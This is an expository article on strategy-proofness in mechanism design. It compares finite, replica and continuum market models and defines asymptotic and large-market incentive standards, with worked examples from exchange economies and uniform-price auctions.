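# Strategy-proofness in finite and continuum markets

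## Truthful reporting, finite markets and continuum markets

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns the reports of a group of participants into an outcome for each of them. An auction turns bids into purchases and payments, and a school-assignment system turns ranked lists into school places. Mechanisms rely on reports because preferences are private. For example, only the bidder knows what a painting is worth to her. Participants can therefore misreport, submitting preferences other than their own in the hope of a better outcome. A mechanism is strategy-proof (SP) if no participant can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report and however many participants there are.

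The textbook example of a strategy-proof mechanism is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100. Bidding 90 instead changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between 90 and 100, and in that case she loses a painting she could have bought at a profit. Bidding 110 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between 100 and 110, and in that case she wins at a loss. Her bid never sets the price she pays, so she gains nothing by misstating her value. If winners paid their own bids, a bid of 100 would earn her nothing even when it won, so she would bid less.

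Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, list four reasons why designers value strategy-proofness. Truthful reporting is optimal whatever a participant believes about the others. Participants don't need to find out what others want or how they will play. People who lack the information or sophistication to game the rule are not at a disadvantage to those who have them. The reports are also useful data, since a school board that collects honest rankings learns which schools families want.

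Some applicants misreport their preferences even under strategy-proof (SP) mechanisms, where truthful reporting is optimal. *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment* classifies slightly more than 7 percent of the applicant rankings it studies as obvious misrepresentations, and its survey evidence suggests that the true share is higher. Still, the laboratory studies that Azevedo and Budish review find significantly less misreporting under SP mechanisms than under easily manipulable ones.

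Strategy-proofness (SP) is also so strict that few mechanisms satisfy it. A mechanism fails if even one participant can gain slightly by misreporting, under even one combination of everyone's preferences. In course allocation, where each student needs several courses, the only mechanisms that are both SP and efficient are dictatorships, in which students choose in turn and the early ones take whatever they like. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that no SP mechanism can produce the competitive equilibrium of an exchange economy. Results like these led economists to look for mechanisms whose departures from SP become negligible in large markets.

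For a formal statement, let a market have $n$ participants. Participant $i$ has a type $t_i$ from a finite list $T$, and her type fixes how much utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, she gets from each outcome. Write $\Phi^n_i(t_i, t_{-i})$ for the outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that she receives when she reports $t_i$ and the other $n-1$ participants report $t_{-i}$. The mechanism is SP if, for every $n$, every true type $t_i$, every misreport $t_i'$ and every $t_{-i}$,

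$$u_{t_i}[\Phi^n_i(t_i, t_{-i})] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}[\Phi^n_i(t_i', t_{-i})].$$

The comparison is ex post. For each realisation of the others' reports, truthful reporting must be at least as good for the agent as any misreport.

### Three models of a large market

Economists have meant at least three things by a large market, and a mechanism can behave well in one and badly in another.

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann modelled a large economy as a continuum, in which participants are like points on a line segment and each has measure zero. Any aggregate, such as the share of participants who report a given type, is then a kind of integral, which doesn't change when a single participant changes their report. Prices computed from those shares don't change either, so every participant is a price-taker by construction.

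Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf took a different approach in 1963. They replicated a small economy, so that four traders become eight, then twelve, and so on, always in the same proportions. Every market in the sequence is finite, so one report still moves a share by $1/n$. Because the proportions are exact, a market that starts exactly at a threshold can stay there at every size. Suppose a rule depends on whether at least half the participants report "heads", and exactly half do in every replica. Then a single participant who switches from "heads" to "tails" changes the result, whether there are ten participants or ten million.

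Random finite markets remove that knife-edge case. The participants' types are independent draws from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), so the realised shares vary from draw to draw. If 100 other people each toss a fair coin, the chance of exactly 50 heads is about 8 percent; with 10,000 people, the chance of exactly 5,000 is about 0.8 percent. A participant who can tip the result only at an exact tie therefore has less reason to try as the market grows. Azevedo and Budish build their large market this way, and Immorlica and Mahdian (2005) and Kojima and Pathak (2009) took a similar approach to matching markets.

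| Model | What grows | What stays fixed | What one report does to the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum | Nothing: the population is infinite from the start | Distribution of types, supply per head | Nothing |
| Replicas | Number of copies of a base economy | Exact share of each type, supply per head | Moves a share by $1/n$, possibly across a threshold at every size |
| Random finite markets | Number of participants drawn | The distribution behind the draws; usually the lists of types and outcomes | Moves a share by $1/n$, but barely changes the odds of any given set of shares |

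Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, fix the set of object types and let the number of participants grow. They otherwise allow any sequence of finite economies, without requiring that the economies be generated by replication or random draws.

The middle column of the table deserves more caution than it usually gets. If the lists of object types and preference types stay fixed while $n$ grows, many participants come to share each ranking and, so long as supply keeps pace, each object comes in many copies. This assumption suits a city with a few dozen schools and thousands of seats. It suits a medical match less well, because hospitals are participants too and their number grows with the number of doctors. Azevedo and Budish concede that their finite list of types is "an important limitation in matching models". The random matching models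 instead let the number of colleges or hospitals grow and fix the length of the list each applicant submits. List length seems to matter in simulations as well. *Approximate Strategy-Proofness in Large, Two-Sided Matching Markets*, a student project by Ankile, Krange and Yagi (2019), found that matching markets come close to strategy-proofness more easily when lists are short. Efficiency results also depend on whether the number of object types is fixed. A lottery that lets people pick objects in random order is asymptotically efficient when that number is fixed, but Liu and Pycia note that Mihai Manea found it can fail to be so when the number grows too.

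Applying a theorem about a continuum market to finite markets also requires a theorem about convergence. A matching is stable if no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. *Continuity of stable marriage correspondences* (2026) proves that whenever stable matchings of growing finite markets converge, their limit is stable in the continuum. The converse, that every stable matching in the continuum is such a limit, holds only if the continuum market has exactly one stable matching. If it has several, then for at least one of them there is a sequence of finite markets whose stable matchings never come near it.

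### Two sources of gain

*Strategyproofness for "Price Takers" as a Desideratum for Market Design*, an early draft by the same pair (Azevedo and Budish, 2011), illustrates the central distinction with two restaurants. In the first, a customer who prefers chicken to fish orders chicken. Her order could conceivably raise tomorrow's price through its effects on the world chicken market, so ordering honestly is not strictly a dominant strategy, but that is no reason to redesign the restaurant. In the second, the waiter considers only first choices, so a customer who asks for chicken after it has run out gets no fish either. A customer who prefers chicken but knows it is popular should therefore ask for fish, however large the restaurant is.

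In the second case, suppose the kitchen has chicken for half the diners and fish for everyone, and nine diners in ten ask for chicken. Each of them gets it with probability $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. If a diner values chicken at 1, fish at 0.8 and an empty plate at 0, her expected value is 0.56 if she truthfully asks for chicken and 0.8 if she asks for fish. She gains about 0.24 by misreporting, whether there are a hundred diners or a million.

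The distinction can be made exact for any anonymous mechanism, meaning one in which a participant's outcome depends only on her own report and on the shares of all reports. Let $U(r, s)$ be her true utility from the outcome that goes to someone who reports $r$ when the shares are $s$. Suppose honesty (reporting $t$) would produce shares $s$, and misreporting as $t'$ would produce $s'$. Her gain is $U(t', s') - U(t, s)$. Add and subtract $U(t', s)$, and it splits in two:

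$$\underbrace{U(t', s) - U(t, s)}_{\text{another type's outcome, aggregates fixed}} \;+\; \underbrace{U(t', s') - U(t', s)}_{\text{shift in the aggregates}}.$$

The first part measures envy, meaning how much she would prefer to be treated as a $t'$ if the shares of reports stayed the same. The second part is what she gains because her report changes the shares, and through them a price, an admission cutoff or the time when an object runs out.

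A participant who does not know the others' reports has to average. Write $P(s \mid r)$ for the probability that the shares come out as $s$ when she reports $r$. Her expected gain, in a form that Azevedo and Budish's 2016 version of *Strategy-proofness in the Large* uses to prove its main theorem on incentives, is

$$\sum_s P(s \mid t)\,[U(t', s) - U(t, s)] \;+\; \sum_s [P(s \mid t') - P(s \mid t)]\,U(t', s).$$

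In a continuum, by assumption, no single report changes the shares, so $P(s \mid t')$ and $P(s \mid t)$ are identical and the second sum is zero. The first sum can still be nonzero. In the odd restaurant, it accounts for the whole 0.24, because the diner who asks for fish frees a portion of chicken for somebody else, which does nothing for her. A continuum model therefore captures manipulation through the first sum but not through the second. Most work on large finite markets shows that the second sum is small or finds the conditions under which it is not.

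In the electricity market that *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) describes, a consumer who under-reports her demand profits only if she shifts the day-ahead clearing price. The supply curve rises in steps, so she shifts the price only when everyone else's total demand is close enough to the edge of a step for her false report to push total demand past it. When there are many consumers whose demands vary independently, the others' total varies over a wider range and is rarely that close to an edge. The probability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of consumers, and the most she can gain falls at the same rate.

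### Four standards of truthfulness

"Truthful in a large market" can now mean several things, depending on what the participant knows when she reports. The most demanding approximate standard keeps the ex post test and relaxes only the size of the gain. A mechanism is asymptotically strategy-proof if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a market size $n_0$ such that, for all $n \ge n_0$, all $t_i$ and $t_i'$, and all $t_{-i}$,

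$$u_{t_i}[\Phi^n_i(t_i, t_{-i})] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}[\Phi^n_i(t_i', t_{-i})] - \varepsilon.$$

The same threshold $n_0$ must work for every possible set of reports by the others. When participants submit rankings without utilities, the condition can be stated in terms of lotteries. *Efficient and fair trading mechanisms for resource exchange in market design* (2020) requires the lottery from honest reporting to stochastically dominate the lottery from any misreport, up to an error of $\varepsilon$. Roughly, for each object on a participant's list, misreporting can raise her chance of getting that object or a better one by at most $\varepsilon$.

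Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L), the standard that Azevedo and Budish propose, changes the participant's information as well. She has a view about the distribution of the others' reports and does not know the reports themselves. Let $\varphi^n(r, m)$ be the lottery she faces if she reports $r$ and the other $n-1$ reports are i.i.d. draws from a distribution $m$. The mechanism is SP-L if, for every $m$ with full support (one that gives every type a positive probability) and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $n_0$ such that, for all $n \ge n_0$ and all $t_i$ and $t_i'$,

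$$u_{t_i}[\varphi^n(t_i, m)] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}[\varphi^n(t_i', m)] - \varepsilon.$$

A mechanism that fails this test is manipulable in the large. The comparison is interim, meaning that it averages over what the others might report. Because $n_0$ can depend on $m$, a market that is large enough under one distribution may be far too small under another. Full support rules out a participant who is certain that all the others will submit the same report, since she may then know that she is exactly on a threshold.

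The i.i.d. assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the guarantee also holds when an agent is unsure which of several distributions the others' reports come from. Suppose she thinks the reports are drawn i.i.d. from one of $K$ full-support distributions but doesn't know which. Each distribution has its own threshold market size. In any market larger than the largest of these $K$ thresholds, she gains at most $\varepsilon$ from misreporting under each distribution, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average.

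The weakest of the standards, approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, drops "for every $m$". There is one distribution $\mu$, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and truth-telling has to be nearly optimal against that one:

$$u_{t_i}[\varphi^n(t_i, \mu)] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}[\varphi^n(t_i', \mu)] - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n \ge n_0.$$

In order of strength, for a $\mu$ with full support:

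$$\text{SP} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{asymptotic SP} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{SP-L} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approximate Bayes-Nash}.$$

An inequality that holds exactly also holds approximately. If a misreport gains at most $\varepsilon$ against every realisation of the others' reports, it gains at most $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever the distribution. Finally, a condition that holds for every $m$ holds for $m = \mu$.

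None of the converse implications holds. The odd restaurant separates the last two standards. If only four in ten diners prefer chicken, and everyone knows this, the kitchen's supply for half the room is almost always enough, and honest ordering is nearly optimal. The rule therefore passes the Bayes-Nash test at this $\mu$. It fails if nine in ten prefer chicken, so it is not SP-L. Designers distrust the Bayes-Nash standard because it ensures that honesty is nearly optimal only while everyone is right about everyone else's tastes.

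Asymptotic strategy-proofness is much more demanding than SP-L in practice. Of the mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L but not SP, only the probabilistic serial rule, which divides objects by lottery, also passes the ex post test. They obtain most of the classification from the first part of the gain, by proving that envy-free mechanisms are SP-L. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that neither SP-L nor asymptotic strategy-proofness guarantees that truth-telling is an exactly dominant strategy for even a fraction of participants in a finite market. They propose a stronger standard, uniform strategy-proofness, to provide this guarantee.

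### A rule that turns on odd and even

An artificial example shows how much the ex post and interim tests can differ. A town asks each of $n$ residents whether they want a park, and builds it only if the number of "yes" answers is even. Residents who want the park get utility 1 if the town builds it and 0 otherwise. The others get utility 0 if the town builds it and 1 otherwise.

Ex post, every resident is always decisive, because switching her answer changes whether the count is even or odd, whatever the others have said. Whenever a resident dislikes the result of answering honestly, she can get the one she likes by lying, for a gain of 1, the largest possible. This is true however large the town is, so the rule is neither SP nor asymptotically strategy-proof.

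Now suppose she does not know the others' answers and thinks each of them says "yes" independently with probability $p$. To find the odds, score each "no" as $+1$ and each "yes" as $-1$. The product of the scores is $+1$ if the number of "yes" answers is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Each of the other residents has an average score of $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, and for independent answers the average of the product is the product of the averages. So among the $n-1$ others,

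$$\Pr(\text{even}) - \Pr(\text{odd}) = (1-2p)^{n-1}.$$

This is also the amount by which saying "no" rather than "yes" changes the probability that the town builds the park. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, it shrinks geometrically as the number of residents grows, so the rule is SP-L. With $p = 0.3$ and eleven residents, it is about 0.0001. If each of the others is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", it is exactly zero with two or more residents. Changing her answer always flips the result, but she has no idea which way, so this power is worthless to her.

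The same formula shows why $n_0$ depends on the distribution and why the definition requires full support. If $p = 0.01$, one answer still changes the probability by 13 percentage points in a town of 101, and by about two parts in a billion in a town of 1,001. If $p = 0$, she is certain the others will all say "no", and one answer changes the probability from 0 to 1 in a town of any size.

Everyone gets the same park or the same empty lot, so nobody can envy anybody, and all of the ex post gain is in the second part of the split. The rule therefore passes the SP-L test rather trivially. Azevedo and Budish make the same point about voting in general: any anonymous rule that gives everyone the same outcome is SP-L, because in the limit no single report affects anything. For such cases they suggest a stricter version, which also requires that, for every type, honesty be strictly better in the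 limit than at least one misreport under at least one distribution. The park rule fails this stricter version because, in the limit, a resident has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

The rule is so sensitive ex post because it lacks continuity. Kalai's *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* shows that, in an equilibrium of a game with many players, no player has much reason to change her action even after seeing what everyone else did. The result needs a continuity condition. In the version that Azevedo and Budish adopt in their 2011 draft, a small change in the shares of other participants taking each action may cause only a small change in anyone's payoff, at every market size. One participant moves those shares by at most $1/n$, so under such a condition her influence shrinks as the market grows, even ex post. The park rule violates the condition because a shift of $1/n$ can reverse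 the result for everyone.

Parity also has no counterpart in a continuum, where the share of "yes" answers is defined but their number is neither odd nor even. Vaccari (2026), in *Market tallies*, uses parity to design a market where only the seller knows how good her product is and only the buyer knows what it is worth to him. Before anyone reports, an independent source such as a registry announces a certified remainder computed from the true numbers of each type. With two seller qualities and two buyer types, the announcement is either "odd" or "even", however many participants there are. The institution computes the same remainder from the reports and cancels all trade if the two differ. A single false report always changes the remainder, so if everyone else is honest, a participant who lies only loses her own trade. In a continuum, the check cannot detect a single false report because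 it leaves the distribution of reports unchanged, so the finite market provides better incentives for truthful reporting.

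## Exchange economies: misreporting demand to move the price

In an exchange economy, traders produce nothing and swap goods they already own, called their endowments. The standard rule for such a market is the Walrasian mechanism, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. Each trader reports her preferences, and the mechanism uses the reports to compute how much of every good each trader would want at any given prices. It then finds prices at which total demand equals total supply and gives each trader the bundle she would choose at those prices if her report were true.

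When all traders report their preferences honestly, the result is Pareto-efficient under standard assumptions, meaning that no other division of the goods would make one trader better off without making another worse off. In a finite market, however, prices depend partly on each trader's report. A seller who overstates how much she wants to keep her goods reduces the supply and raises the price. Nobody can detect the misreport, because she trades exactly as an honest person with those preferences would.

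### Hurwicz's theorem

Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 result applies to more than the Walrasian mechanism. According to *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, it shows that there is an ordinary exchange economy in which every mechanism that selects Pareto-efficient allocations and has a no-trade option gives some trader a reason to misreport. A mechanism has a no-trade option if no trader ends up worse off, according to her own report, than if she had kept her endowment.

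An example with two traders shows why. One owns a unit of good $x$, the other a unit of good $y$, and each gets utility $\sqrt{xy}$ from holding amounts $x$ and $y$ of the goods. With these preferences, an efficient division gives the first trader the same share $t$ of both goods and the second trader the rest. Their utilities are $t$ and $1-t$, so at least one trader gets no more than 0.5. Suppose it is the $x$-owner.

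She can report instead that a unit of $y$ is worth half a unit of $x$ to her, so that her utility appears to be $x + y/2$. Efficiency now requires the $y$-owner to hold twice as much $y$ as $x$. If he keeps $Y$ units of $y$, he gets $Y/2$ units of $x$, and she is left with $1 - Y/2$ of $x$ and $1 - Y$ of $y$. By her report, this must be worth at least the one unit of $x$ she started with:

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{Y}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - Y) \;\ge\; 1, \quad\text{so}\quad Y \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

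(The only other efficient divisions leave her no $y$ and at most half the $x$, and the no-trade option excludes them.) She therefore gets at least 3/4 of a unit of $x$ and half a unit of $y$, so her true utility is at least $\sqrt{3/8}$, or about 0.61. The $y$-owner could do the same with the goods reversed. Whichever of them gets a utility of 0.5 or less by reporting honestly can therefore gain by lying. The argument assumes only that the mechanism is efficient and includes the no-trade option.

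A designer who insists on strategy-proofness in a finite market must therefore give up some efficiency. Jackson and Barbera (1995) characterise the strategy-proof rules, under which traders can exchange goods only in a finite number of proportions fixed in advance. The outcome stays inefficient even in the limit as the economy grows. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, point out that the characterisation also assumes anonymity and non-bossiness, the condition that nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself.

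The loss appears under a rule that swaps $x$ for $y$ one for one and rations the side that wants to trade more. Suppose there are equally many owners of each good and everyone has utility $x^{0.8}y^{0.2}$. The $x$-owners want to sell 0.2 units each, while the $y$-owners want to buy 0.8 each. After rationing, an $x$-owner would sell a little more $x$ for anything above one $y$ per unit, and a $y$-owner would offer up to sixteen. The rule prevents these trades, however large the market is. Raising the price of $x$ in response to the excess demand would allow them, but traders could then move the price by exaggerating or understating how much they wanted to trade.

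### One false report among many

To see how the gain from misreporting depends on market size, suppose $n$ traders each own one unit of $x$, another $n$ each own one unit of $y$, and all have utility $\sqrt{xy}$. One $x$-owner reports the utility function $x^a y^{1-a}$, where $a = 1/2$ is the truthful report, and everyone else reports truthfully.

Set the price of $y$ at 1 and write $p$ for the price of $x$. A trader with weight $a$ on $x$ spends the fraction $a$ of her wealth on $x$. The misreporter's wealth is $p$, so she keeps $a$ units of $x$. The other $n-1$ owners of $x$ keep half a unit each, and each $y$-owner, with wealth 1, buys $1/(2p)$ units. Demand for $x$ equals supply when

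$$a + \frac{n-1}{2} + \frac{n}{2p} = n, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{n}{n+1-2a}.$$

She sells $1-a$ units at this price and receives $(1-a)n/(n+1-2a)$ units of $y$. Her true utility is

$$U_n(a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,n}{n+1-2a}},$$

which is 0.5 if she is honest. Setting the derivative of the expression under the root to zero gives $2a^2 - 2(n+1)a + (n+1) = 0$, and the root between 0 and 1 is her best report:

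$$a^* = \frac{n+1-\sqrt{n^2-1}}{2}, \qquad U_n(a^*) = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\left(n+\sqrt{n^2-1}\right)}}.$$

No other kind of false report would serve her better, because at any price she brings about, the others' demands determine how much $x$ is left for her, and she could have reached the same point by choosing a suitable weight.

| Traders on each side | Best reported weight | Price of $x$ | True utility | Gain over honesty |
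|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaches 1 | rises without limit | approaches 0.707 | approaches 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 1.155 | 0.518 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.005 | 0.5006 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 1.00005 | 0.500006 | 0.000006 |

With one trader on each side, she can keep almost all her $x$ and still get half the $y$. She cannot report a weight of exactly 1, because then she would sell nothing. For large $n$, her best report is $a^* \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{4n}$ and her utility is $U_n(a^*) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{16n^2}$, so her gain falls by a factor of about a hundred as $n$ rises from 10 to 100.

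The square comes from the two parts of the gain. Suppose she overstates her weight by a small amount $\delta$. If the price stayed at 1, she would lose about $\delta^2$, because the honest bundle is the best she can afford at that price and small departures from an optimum cost little. But the overstatement also raises the price of $x$ by about $2\delta/n$, which is worth about $\delta/(2n)$ to her. Her net gain is roughly

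$$\frac{\delta}{2n} - \delta^2,$$

which is largest at $\delta = 1/(4n)$, where it equals $1/(16n^2)$. As the market grows, she has less influence over the price and also less reason to use it.

The other $x$-owners gain more from her lie than she does, because they sell at the higher price without distorting their own bundles. With ten traders on each side, they gain about 0.0013 each, twice her gain. If all $n$ owners of $x$ reported the same weight $a$, the price would be $1/(2(1-a))$ and each of them would get utility $\sqrt{a/2}$, which approaches 0.707 as $a$ approaches 1, whatever $n$ is. A cartel of all the sellers therefore keeps its power over the price in a market of any size, and the large-market results concern traders who misreport alone.

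### A menu that one report cannot change

In a continuum market, one person's misreport does not move the price at all. Peter Hammond worked out the consequences in 1979. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) restates his result as a characterisation: a mechanism in such an economy is incentive-compatible when people choose from menus that do not depend on their own characteristics.

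For an anonymous mechanism, the proof takes a few lines. Let $F(\alpha, \eta)$ be the bundle that goes to a trader who reports type $\eta$ when the distribution of reports is $\alpha$. Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, writes the incentive constraint in a form that reduces here to

$$F(\alpha, \theta) \;\succsim_\theta\; F(\alpha, \eta) \quad \text{for all } \alpha, \theta, \eta,$$

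where $\succsim_\theta$ means "is at least as good for type $\theta$ as". The same $\alpha$ appears on both sides, because one trader's report cannot change the distribution. Now collect the bundles $F(\alpha, \eta)$ for all possible reports $\eta$ into a menu $M(\alpha)$. The constraint requires every trader to get her favourite feasible bundle from this menu. Conversely, any mechanism that computes a menu from $\alpha$ and gives each trader her favourite item is strategy-proof, since she cannot change the menu and has no reason to misstate what she likes on it. In the Walrasian mechanism, the menu is the set of trades that cost nothing on balance at the market-clearing prices.

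If the mechanism must also be efficient, there is little freedom in choosing the menu. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, considers efficient allocations in which people trade at common prices after lump-sum taxes and subsidies. When the possible types form a smooth, connected range, the tax or subsidy must be the same for all types. Otherwise some traders could gain by imitating a slightly different type with a larger subsidy, whose bundle is almost what they would buy with the extra money. With only two types, taxes and subsidies can differ. In Hammond's example, scholars receive mostly books and prodigals mostly conspicuous luxuries. The mechanism can tax the scholars to subsidise the prodigals because neither type prefers the other's bundle.

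In a continuum, any finite group has measure zero and cannot move prices, but its members can still trade with each other on the side. If the official menu lets one type buy a good more cheaply than another, the first can buy it for the second. Hammond's 1998 paper gives conditions under which a mechanism immune to such deals must charge everyone the same constant price per unit for each tradeable good.

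Traders who report honestly may still fail to deliver what they promised to sell. Hammond (2016), in *Designing a strategyproof spot market mechanism with many traders*, therefore adds a system of warehouses. Traders deposit their goods before anyone withdraws any, and a trader who deposits less than she promised can withdraw only goods worth as much as her deposit.

A designer can also offer each trader in a finite market a menu that ignores her own report, but different traders then face different menus, so their purchases and sales may not balance. Córdoba and Hammond set one trader aside to absorb the imbalance. They divide the rest into two groups of roughly equal size, and each group trades at prices that depend only on the other group's reports. Small transaction fees leave a surplus of goods, which is meant to keep the balancing trader from losing. For a broad class of random economies,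 the probability that anyone can gain by misreporting when the others are honest goes to zero as the number of traders grows. Córdoba and Hammond call this asymptotic strategy-proofness, but unlike the ex post standard of the same name, it limits the probability of a gain and not its size.

### Why prices must vary continuously

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved the main convergence result for the Walrasian mechanism. The most a consumer can gain by manipulating prices goes to zero if the economy grows by replication, or if the growing economies converge to one at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous. This correspondence maps each economy to its set of market-clearing prices, and continuity means that a small change in the economy produces only a small change in that set.

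A simple bound shows what continuity contributes. Let $v(p)$ be the highest utility a trader can afford at prices $p$. Honesty gives her $v(p)$. A false report that moves prices to $p'$ gives her some bundle she can afford at $p'$, which is worth at most $v(p')$. Her gain is therefore at most

$$v(p') - v(p).$$

One report makes up only about $1/n$ of the economy. If the limit economy has a single equilibrium price vector and prices are continuous there, $p$ and $p'$ both converge to it, so the bound goes to zero.

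Without continuity, the gain from misreporting can stay the same size however large the market gets. Suppose nuts and bolts are useful only in pairs, so that a trader with $x$ nuts and $y$ bolts gets utility $\min(x, y)$. Each of $n$ traders owns one unit of nuts, and other traders own $n - \tfrac12$ units of bolts between them. If everyone reports honestly, each trader demands equal amounts of the two goods at any positive prices, so half a unit of nuts goes unsold. The price of nuts must therefore be zero, and their owners get nothing.

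Now suppose one nut-owner reports that nuts and bolts are one-for-one substitutes for her. If nuts are cheaper than bolts, she keeps all of hers, and nuts become the scarce good. If nuts are more expensive, she sells all of hers, and there is again a surplus of nuts. So the market clears only when the prices are equal. She then holds 3/4 of a unit of nuts and 1/4 of a unit of bolts, which leaves everyone else with $n - \tfrac34$ units of each. For any $n$, her true utility rises from 0 to 1/4, and every other nut-owner's rises from 0 to 1/2.

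As $n$ grows, the ratio of bolts to nuts approaches one. In the limit economy, supplies match exactly and any price clears the market, but any surplus of nuts makes them worthless. The price correspondence is therefore discontinuous at the limit economy. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, constructs a one-good market with the same defect. Because the other buyers' demand is flat, a single buyer can push the price from 1 to almost 0 at any market size.

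As the economy is replicated, any surplus grows until a single owner cannot eliminate it. If there are 5 percent fewer bolts than nuts in every replica, the surplus of nuts exceeds one unit once there are more than twenty nut-owners. A single owner can withhold at most one unit, so she can no longer raise the price of nuts above zero. If supplies match exactly in every replica, the equal price that she brings about by lying would also clear the market under honest reports. She could then gain only if her report made the mechanism switch from one market-clearing price to another.

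Random variation helps because, as with the earlier coin tosses, a large market is rarely so evenly balanced that one trader can move the price much. If chance decided whether each trader owned a unit of nuts or a unit of bolts, a trader who didn't know the totals would expect to gain very little by lying. The Walrasian mechanism is envy-free, in the sense that everyone chooses from the same set of net trades, so by Azevedo and Budish's theorem it is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L), although the nuts and bolts example shows why it fails the ex post test.

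Watt objects that the continuity condition can be hard to apply because it concerns equilibrium prices, while a designer would rather check a property of the traders' preferences. Others have extended the argument beyond ordinary exchange, including to pseudo-markets, where people use tokens to buy chances of getting objects. Echenique and colleagues prove a similar result for lotteries over bundles of indivisible goods. In their model, a false report changes the allocation problem that the mechanism solves, and they bound how much this changes everyone's lotteries. Truthful reporting is therefore nearly optimal for every set of reports close enough to a reference economy, but the designer must specify that economy in advance.

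### From small gains to honest reports

Traders may tell large lies even when they gain little from lying. If many false reports are almost as good as the truth, traders might choose ones far from it, and together they could move prices a long way. *Incentive compatibility and competitive allocations* (Jackson, 1992) addresses the size of individual lies. As Watt describes the result, the continuity condition of Postlewaite and Roberts also ensures that the distance between a trader's true preferences and her optimal report goes to zero. In the square-root economy, that distance is about $1/(4n)$.

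That calculation assumed that everyone else was honest. Suppose instead that all the traders misreport. Let every $x$-owner report weight $a$ on $x$ and every $y$-owner report weight $a$ on $y$, and ask when no trader wants to change her weight. If one $x$-owner switches to weight $b$, the price of $x$ becomes

$$p = \frac{n(1-a)}{n-(n-1)a-b},$$

and her true utility is $\sqrt{b(1-b)p}$. This is largest at $b = a$ when $(1-a)/a = (n-1)/n$, which gives

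$$a = \frac{n}{2n-1}.$$

With one trader on each side, both claim to want only their own good, and they do not trade at all. With two on each side, each trader reports a weight of 2/3 on their own good, and with ten, about 0.526. The two sides' misreports offset each other, so the price stays at 1, but everyone trades too little. Each trader's utility is 0.471 with two on each side and 0.4993 with ten, compared with 0.5 if all were honest. This loss also falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, and as $n$ grows the reports approach the truth and the allocation approaches the competitive outcome.

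Jackson and Manelli (1997), in *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that traders have reached an equilibrium. They let each consumer report any demand function that does at least as well as her true one in some situation she finds plausible. They identify conditions under which, as the economy grows, all the market-clearing prices and allocations of the reported economy approximate competitive equilibria of the true one. In their working paper, *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1994), they state that the result requires restrictions on beliefs.

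The market for nuts and bolts shows what can go wrong without such restrictions. Suppose there are 5 percent fewer bolts than nuts, so that the price of nuts would be zero under honest reporting, but every nut-owner wrongly believes that the totals differ by at most one unit. Each then has a reason to report that the two goods are perfect substitutes. If they all do, nuts sell at the same price as bolts, however large the market is, and the outcome is far from the competitive one.

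## Uniform-price and double auctions: bidding for less to pay less

A seller with many identical units, such as treasury bills or emission permits, can use the Walrasian mechanism with money as the other good. Economists call this a uniform-price auction. Each bidder states what she would pay for a first unit, a second unit and so on. The units go to the highest bids, and all winners pay the same market-clearing price per unit. Any price between the highest losing bid and the lowest winning bid clears the market. The examples below use the highest losing bid.

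With one unit for sale, this is the second-price auction, in which bidders have no reason to misstate their values. Milton Friedman argued in 1960 that the US Treasury should sell its debt at a uniform price. In a 1992 joint report, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve expected that bids would then "reflect the true nature of investor preferences". *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that bids need not do so when bidders want more than one unit.

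Suppose two units are for sale. Bidder A values each at 10, and bidder B wants only one and values it at 8.

| A's two bids | B's bid | Price | A wins | A's surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 8 | 8 | Two units | 4 | 16 |
| 10 and 0 | 8 | 0 | One unit | 10 | 0 |

If A bids honestly, she wins both units, and B's losing bid sets the price at 8. If A bids for only one unit, B wins the other, and the price falls to zero because the highest losing bid is now A's own bid of zero for a second unit. Economists call this demand reduction. A loses the surplus of 2 she would have made on the second unit but pays 8 less for the first, so she gains 6 on balance. The seller earns nothing, and one unit goes to B, who values it less than A does.

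A has no reason to lower her bid for the first unit. That bid can set the price only if it loses, and then she wins and pays nothing. But her bid for the second unit can set the price she pays for the first, so she may gain by lowering it. The more units a bidder expects to win, the more she saves by lowering the price, so large bidders shade their bids more than small ones.

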